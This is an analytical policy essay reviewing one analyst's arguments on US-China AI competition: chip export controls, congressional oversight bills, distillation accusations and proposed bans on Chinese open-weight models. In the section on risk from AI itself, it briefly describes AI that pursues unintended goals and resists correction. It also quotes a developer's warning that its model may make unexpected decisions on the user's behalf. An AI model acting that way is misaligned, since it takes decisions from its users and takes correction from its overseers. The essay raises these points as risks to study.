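The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half, and the H200 matches the H100. The White House spokesman Kush Desai therefore had a point when he defended the H20 deal by saying that the chip already had Chinese competitors. That defense doesn't apply to the H200, which is about twice as fast at arithmetic as Huawei's best chip. Sobolik's colleague David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips, which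 Washington still won't let the company sell to China, were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith, 2026).

The effect on China also depends on how many chips it gets. Epoch AI estimates that all the compute in China equaled about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The table treats every chip as an H200, which overstates the compute approved and requested if some of the chips were weaker models.

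| Volume | Chips | Addition to China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter, at $30,000 a chip | 80,000 | 4% |
| Approved by the Commerce Department | 879,000 | 44% |
| Requested by the companies | 3.4 million | 170% |

The approved chips alone would have roughly equalled everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026, so Sobolik was right to treat the decision as a large one. But the deliveries were small. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) judged that the deal would probably not fundamentally change China's computing power, and that judgment has held up so far.

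### The letter to Lutnick and the Chinese military

In July 2025 Huang told CNN that Americans need not worry about China's military using American chips, because it didn't need them. Soon afterwards Sobolik signed an open letter with former Trump administration officials and other national security specialists, urging Lutnick not to allow the sales. They conceded that most buyers of the H20 were "nominally civilian" companies, but they expected the Chinese military to use both the chips and the AI models that ran on them. Days later, news outlets reported that the military had submitted several procurement requests for the H20 and other Nvidia hardware over the previous year.

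Those requests are good evidence against Huang's claim that the military had no need for the chips, but they don't show how many it received. An army that wants a few thousand chips for its own systems can probably get them through smugglers whether or not Washington licenses sales to ByteDance, so a ban on sales is a poor way to keep chips from the military in particular. The letter's argument about models is more persuasive. If civilian companies build better models with better chips, the military benefits without buying any hardware. Sobolik gives the example of XSimVerse, a Chinese military simulation product for tasks such as drone training, built to work with DeepSeek's model.

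The approvals released in November 2026 also support the signatories. Desai had defended the H20 deal by saying that licensing would protect national security, but the US government approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Tencent has called its listing a mistake.

### The government's share

Sobolik objected to the revenue share as well as the sales. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump's China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*, he called the arrangement unprecedented and said it gave the executive branch "an interest in selling very precious American AI technology to China." Trump had already suggested that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in exchange for 30 to 50 percent of the revenue.

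However, the sums are small. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, and the federal government spends several times that every day. Sobolik calls the H20 payment a "negligible kickback" in the same article where he warns that American policy is for sale. A negligible payment can't be much of a motive, but it may still do harm as a precedent by giving other companies a model for offering to pay.

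His other explanation, that Trump was "trying to win a trade dispute with China, but not necessarily a Cold War," fits events better. In 2025 Beijing was restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers needed, so Washington had reason to offer something in exchange for them. A president who mainly wants a trade settlement will treat chip controls as something to bargain with. Sobolik sees them as part of a long contest that one side will lose, and he doesn't think they should be negotiable at all.

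### Chilson and the AI Overwatch Act

Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump approved H200 sales to China. The bill would have required the administration to notify Congress before licensing any chip at least as capable as the H20 for sale to an adversary, and would have given lawmakers 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

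Mast's committee approved a revised version of the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. It would require a licence to export chips above a certain power, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Sales of chips above a second, higher threshold would be illegal. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years but regretted that the bill did not ban the H200, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sacks endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president in dealing with China.

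Congress would find it hard to block a licence, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales and has never stopped one that way. The ban on the most powerful chips is the part of the bill that would bind a president who wanted to sell.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the bill in the Wall Street Journal on 27 May 2026. Sobolik replied in June with *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*. He summarises Chilson as arguing that the restrictions would make American companies less competitive globally and that the United States could lose the AI race as a result. Sobolik thinks both objections rest on the false premise that a country can trade with an adversary without any real harm to its security. He also denied that the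 controls were materially harming Nvidia. In February Huang had said that demand for computing was growing exponentially and predicted that Nvidia's next generation of chips would extend its lead.

Nvidia's later results support Sobolik, and they are stronger evidence than a chief executive's boasts. Its revenue in the quarter it reported on 17 November was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. The licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of that. A company growing this fast doesn't need Chinese customers to pay for its research, and buyers elsewhere will take most of the chips it can't sell in China.

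Strong demand is a weaker answer to the long-term worry about what Huawei might become. Huawei could have the Chinese market to itself for a decade and then export at low prices, as Chinese companies did in some of the industries Sobolik listed in his reply to Ginn. Nvidia's 2026 orders don't rule that out. But the bill would make little difference to that risk. Beijing is already reserving much of its market for Chinese chipmakers, so Chilson would need to show that Beijing would stop doing so without the bill.

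On 25 June Sobolik discussed export controls with Mast and Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the Senate version, at Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026). Mast said the United States could keep and even extend its lead if it kept American chips out of China. The Senate version had Democratic cosponsors, including Elizabeth Warren, and by 14 July Banks had got it into the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). In early December the defence bill still included it, with the minimum ban on Blackwell sales shortened to 18 months, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

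### Dependence or capability

The two sides disagree most about what China does with the chips it buys. Huang expected Chinese companies to become dependent on Nvidia, while Sobolik expects China to keep the capability it gains from the chips and continue building its own.

Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies need a steady supply that Washington is prepared to stop. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years after sales end, so a cutoff slows the growth of China's compute without reducing what it already has. Beijing can also admit enough chips to relieve the worst shortages and reserve the remaining demand for Huawei, which is close to what it did in 2026. Even some China hawks who were less worried than Sobolik about the H200 doubted that dependence would last. James Mulvenon, whose research helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction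 the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC, told Reuters that Beijing had made clear it did not want to depend on Nvidia long term, so any gains would probably be "transitory."

Sobolik seems to have underestimated how serious Beijing was about keeping Nvidia's chips out. When Chinese officials summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over supposed security flaws in the H20, he thought they were "trying to shake Nvidia down," perhaps to get better chips. Better chips did follow four months later, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, which suggests that it wanted to protect its own industry and was not only haggling. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market.

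The dependence argument was stronger before 2022, when Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and built their data centres and software around them, even though Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014. The October 2022 controls hurt because of that dependence, so the strategy Sobolik defends draws on leverage that years of open sales created. But Washington has now used that leverage, and Beijing has every reason to avoid becoming so dependent again. New sales would mostly give China computing power, in whatever quantity Beijing chose to accept. It accepted only a small quantity in 2026, but until Congress acts, American law does not stop it from buying several hundred thousand more chips under licences like those the Commerce Department has already approved.

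## The AI race as a cold war, and what to do about Chinese models

Sobolik opposes bargaining over chips because he expects the AI race to have a winner, and he thinks a CCP win would be very hard to reverse. According to the announcement of the launch event for his robotics paper, Hudson Institute's *Countering Communist Cyborgs* (2025), the country that leads in AI will decide whether the technology mainly serves liberty or tyranny.

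Sobolik bases this view on his reading of what the party means by security. China's 2015 National Security Law defines it as the relative absence of threats to, among other things, the state's power to govern, its territory, its economic development and "other major national interests." In the Hudson Institute white paper, Sobolik argues that American strategy tries to reduce threats while the CCP tries to eliminate them. He quotes Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation, who says this "unlimited view" pushes the party to act before a threat emerges. If so, American reassurance would achieve almost nothing, because a powerful democracy threatens one-party rule whatever it promises.

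The law's list is broad, but a broad definition of security doesn't show how much risk Beijing will take to achieve that security. The contrast with Washington is also exaggerated. When Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States needed as large a lead in chips as possible, he too was trying to prevent a threat before it emerged.

### The atomic bomb analogy

Sobolik compares the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research, and an American programme that began with $6,000 in 1940 grew to $2 billion within five years. Germany lacked uranium and heavy water, and it also lacked many of the scientists it needed because the Nazis were persecuting them. Sobolik thinks that if Stalin had got the bomb first, Soviet power would have reached much further into Europe.

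Parts of the Cold War comparison fit AI well. Advanced chips, like uranium, are a scarce input that a country can deny to a rival. Theft also mattered in the nuclear race, where Soviet spies sped up their country's programme by stealing American designs.

But AI models improve by degrees, unlike a bomb, which either works or doesn't, so a developer a few months behind can offer a product that is nearly as good. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Stalin still tightened his hold on Eastern Europe during that time. Sobolik concedes that winning the race to the bomb did not guarantee victory in the Cold War. The analogy would be much stronger if AI began improving itself so quickly that a lead of months became permanent, but he doesn't make that argument in the white paper.

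He also mentions that Hitler had withdrawn political support from the German programme by 1942. For most of the war, then, the Americans were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Sobolik adds that the Soviet programme started that same year, but the Americans had been hurrying because they feared Germany. Washington has better information this time, because China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

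### Compute, cheap adoption and robots

Sobolik thinks the United States and China are approaching the AI race differently. The United States is spending heavily on chips and electricity, hoping to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at new tasks in new settings. China is subsidising companies to put cheaper AI into factories and machines as fast as possible. China passed the United States in factory robots per worker in 2021 and Germany by 2023. Sobolik compares China's approach with Huawei's subsidised rise in telecommunications.

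*Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, supports much of this. According to a summary in The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, Chinese developers improve their models with real-world data from factories and robots. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics is more doubtful. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he separates the race for the most capable models from the races for adoption at home and abroad, and suggests that China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

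Chinese developers are also still building very large models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the other lines of development partly to constraints on the industry. So Chinese developers may be pursuing cheap adoption less as a rival theory of victory than Sobolik suggests, and more because they are short of chips.

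He worries about robots partly for military reasons. China brought a robot dog with a mounted rifle to a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and Chinese military writers have discussed using humanoids in street fighting in Taiwan, where heavy casualties might otherwise deter an invasion. The technology is still far from mature, and fewer than 30 percent of the humanoids that entered a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025 finished it.

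Sobolik would ban Chinese robots and their components from the United States and force Chinese parent companies to sell their American robotics subsidiaries. He would help American manufacturers with low-interest government financing and waive tariffs on parts from allies. He also wants export controls on sensors and on ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion, because Chinese makers of humanoid robots still depend on foreign ones.

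European and Japanese companies make the best ball screws, so those controls would need allied support, and Sobolik names Germany as one of the allies to win over. Yet the same paper suggests secondary sanctions to discourage BMW and Mercedes from putting Chinese AI in their cars. Germany would be less likely to help with the controls while the United States was threatening its carmakers with sanctions. The component ban also hurts American makers of farm robots, who can't find motors and batteries outside China at an acceptable price. Sobolik acknowledges that replacing Chinese batteries will take longer than replacing sensors.

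### The risk from AI itself

The white paper quotes Elon Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots annihilate humanity within five to ten years. Sobolik sees only a small chance of robots "gaining consciousness and destroying humanity." He thinks it is far more likely that a hostile government will use an AI advantage to steal technology, sabotage infrastructure, and spy on or attack Americans.

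Misuse is the easier danger to document. Attackers breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to a joint report by two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The other danger is losing control of AI. Researchers who fear this worry about software that pursues goals its developers did not intend and is capable enough to resist correction. Such software would not need consciousness, feelings or a robot body. Moonshot warns of a very mild version of the problem in its own notes on K3, saying the model may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are ambiguous.

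Racing makes this danger worse because safety testing takes time. A developer that believes a rival is weeks behind has a strong reason to shorten the tests, and each government can truthfully say that slowing down alone would give up the lead. If the resulting system escapes control, both countries lose, and it matters little whose laboratory built it. Sobolik leaves out this outcome when he describes the race as having a winner and a loser.

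One reply to this objection is that a leader with a two-year advantage has time to test carefully, and denying chips to China is one way to get that advantage. But American companies also race one another, so a lead over China alone may not make them much more cautious. Domestic rules or an agreement between the companies would have to make them use the time for testing.

### Trade deals and talks on AI

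Sobolik makes his fullest case against bargaining in *Thinking Too Small*, an essay for the Reagan Institute. He compares Trump's optimism about working with Beijing to Roosevelt's trust in Stalin. He argues that Stalin alarmed the Americans by pushing too far, whereas Xi advances in steps too small to provoke them, such as building artificial islands and sending more aircraft toward Taiwan. Sobolik blames Washington's poor response on Trump's wish for a trade deal, which he also saw as the motive for the H20 sales.

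His main example of a security measure traded away is student visas, which the administration used in 2025 to obtain six months of rare earth exports from Beijing. Sobolik would have used them to protect Taiwan, cutting the number available to Chinese students by 100 for each Chinese military incursion. This would punish officials who want their children educated in America, without military escalation.

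Sobolik is right that a government shouldn't trade away something valuable for a temporary favour. But his strategy also depends on building a rare earth supply outside China, and six months of imports could allow more time to do that.

The visa cuts could also deprive the United States of talent. In May 2026, responding to new Chinese travel bans on professionals at private AI companies, Sobolik stressed investment in American education to develop talent at home (Hudson Institute, *US-China AI Competition and Beijing's Travel Ban on AI Researchers*, 2026). The bans suggest that Beijing fears losing these people. In Sobolik's account of the atomic bomb, Germany suffered because it drove away scientists it needed. Welcoming Chinese researchers, while screening for the espionage he worries about, would therefore seem a natural way to exploit the party's weakness.

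Washington has started to negotiate with China over AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, it announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries needed some joint guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

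Such talks make sense even if Washington doesn't trust Beijing, because both governments would suffer if an AI system caused an accident during a military crisis, or if criminals used powerful models to attack banks. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, during one of the most dangerous periods of their cold war, and Sobolik himself calls negotiation a normal part of diplomacy "even amid a cold war." The United States could open a channel for reporting incidents without giving China any chips.

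The danger he describes would arise if Beijing made its cooperation on safety conditional on something else, and there are signs that it might. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations against Moonshot, demanded an end to sanctions threats, and called for more dialogue on AI. American negotiators could accept the dialogue and refuse the condition.

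### Kimi K3 and distillation

Sobolik's August 2026 article for Civitas Outlook starts from those accusations. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, so the developer gets some of the benefit of the first model's training without paying for it.

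Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him for the statement, but CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the charge lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models followed American ones. A short interval limits how much a developer can copy but doesn't rule out copying, because the developer can add the American model's answers late in training. The accusation is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

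Sobolik's claim that K3 is more capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 mostly agrees with Moonshot's published results. K3 scored higher on all eight coding tests but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (43.5 to 49.8). However, Kratsios said Moonshot copied Fable, and Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable overall. Either distillation or ordinary progress could produce that result.

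British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking. K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, and American developers block many answers about hacking.

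Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, probably obtained in Thailand. If he is right, K3 is weak evidence of what a laboratory can do without advanced American chips, and Moonshot's access to them strengthens Sobolik's case for better enforcement.

He also wants sanctions and export controls that would make distillers lose more than they gain. Nvidia's Huang would treat distillation as a breach of terms of use and leave it to the courts. Sobolik is right that lawsuits would deter very little, because a Chinese company with few American assets has little to fear from an American court judgment. But the record of blacklisting is not encouraging either. In September 2026, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, released a model that the US government called the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts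 exports to named companies.

### The open letter

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared two days after the accusation, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. It never mentions China. The signatories argue that open-weight models let a hospital or a small company do routine work cheaply and pay for the most capable models only when it needs them. A company that runs a model itself also keeps control of its data and can't be locked in by one supplier.

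They admit that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed. The point about testing is sound, but the comparison with open-source software goes too far. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, and while tests can find bad behaviour, they can't prove that none is hidden.

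Sobolik sees the letter as an example of American companies blocking security measures that would cost them revenue. He compares this to residents who oppose construction near their homes, and recalls that Nike and Coca-Cola reportedly lobbied against the ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour. Some signatories do have an obvious interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and DoorDash uses Chinese open models.

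But both sides have financial interests. Restrictions on Chinese models would help companies that compete with them. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell mostly closed models, which free ones undercut, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not.

Sobolik also suggests that the letter persuaded the administration to hold back. The timing makes this doubtful, since Kratsios had declared strong support for open-weight models two days before the letter, in the same statement that accused Moonshot. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, Washington had still not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

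### Whether to ban Chinese models

Because officials can't easily track distillation as it happens, Sobolik asks the administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. A ban would be a poor punishment because companies can download the weights for free, so a Chinese developer may lose very little money if it loses American users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report found that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. A ban would hurt developers more once they charge large users, which the House committees say they have started doing.

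The better argument for a ban is about security and dependence. Chinese models can carry the party's censorship. Sobolik notes that DeepSeek's R1 avoids questions about Xi, the zero-COVID policy and internet controls, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported censorship and security weaknesses. The House chairmen also cite Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to find than network equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

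How much this matters depends on the use. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. This removes the most direct route for sending customers' data to China, and a chatbot can help with a booking even if it avoids questions about Xi. A model that writes software for a power company poses a more serious risk, because a flaw that testers missed could let an intruder into the company's systems.

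Dependence on Chinese models also differs from dependence on Huawei. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. An American company would keep the versions it had, but it might have to pay for better ones or switch. That would be expensive for a firm that had built its products around Chinese models, but much less dangerous than relying on a telecommunications network that Beijing could interfere with.

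Sobolik concedes that deterring distillation could "compromise the viability of thousands of small businesses" that rely on free or cheap models. He also grants that trade with China made Americans richer, citing an estimate that prices would have been more than 25 percent higher if Chinese imports had stayed at their level before China joined the World Trade Organization. But he complains that the promised political change in China never came and the harm to US security kept growing. His real disagreement with the signatories is over whether openness now harms US security more than it helps growth and innovation. A blanket ban on open-weight models would settle that question the same way for Airbnb and the power company.

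The House chairmen propose narrower restrictions, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, require better records of which models companies use, and support American open-weight alternatives. This would restrict Chinese models where a hidden flaw would do the most damage and leave most small firms alone. The plan could fail if companies can't tell which products contain a Chinese model, in which case Sobolik's simpler rule would look better.

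Neither approach would have protected the South Korean banks, because an American ban doesn't stop attackers from downloading a model. A ban would mainly change which models American companies build with. The House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price those companies want. Until it does, small firms would bear much of the cost of a ban, while Chinese developers could keep releasing models to everyone else.
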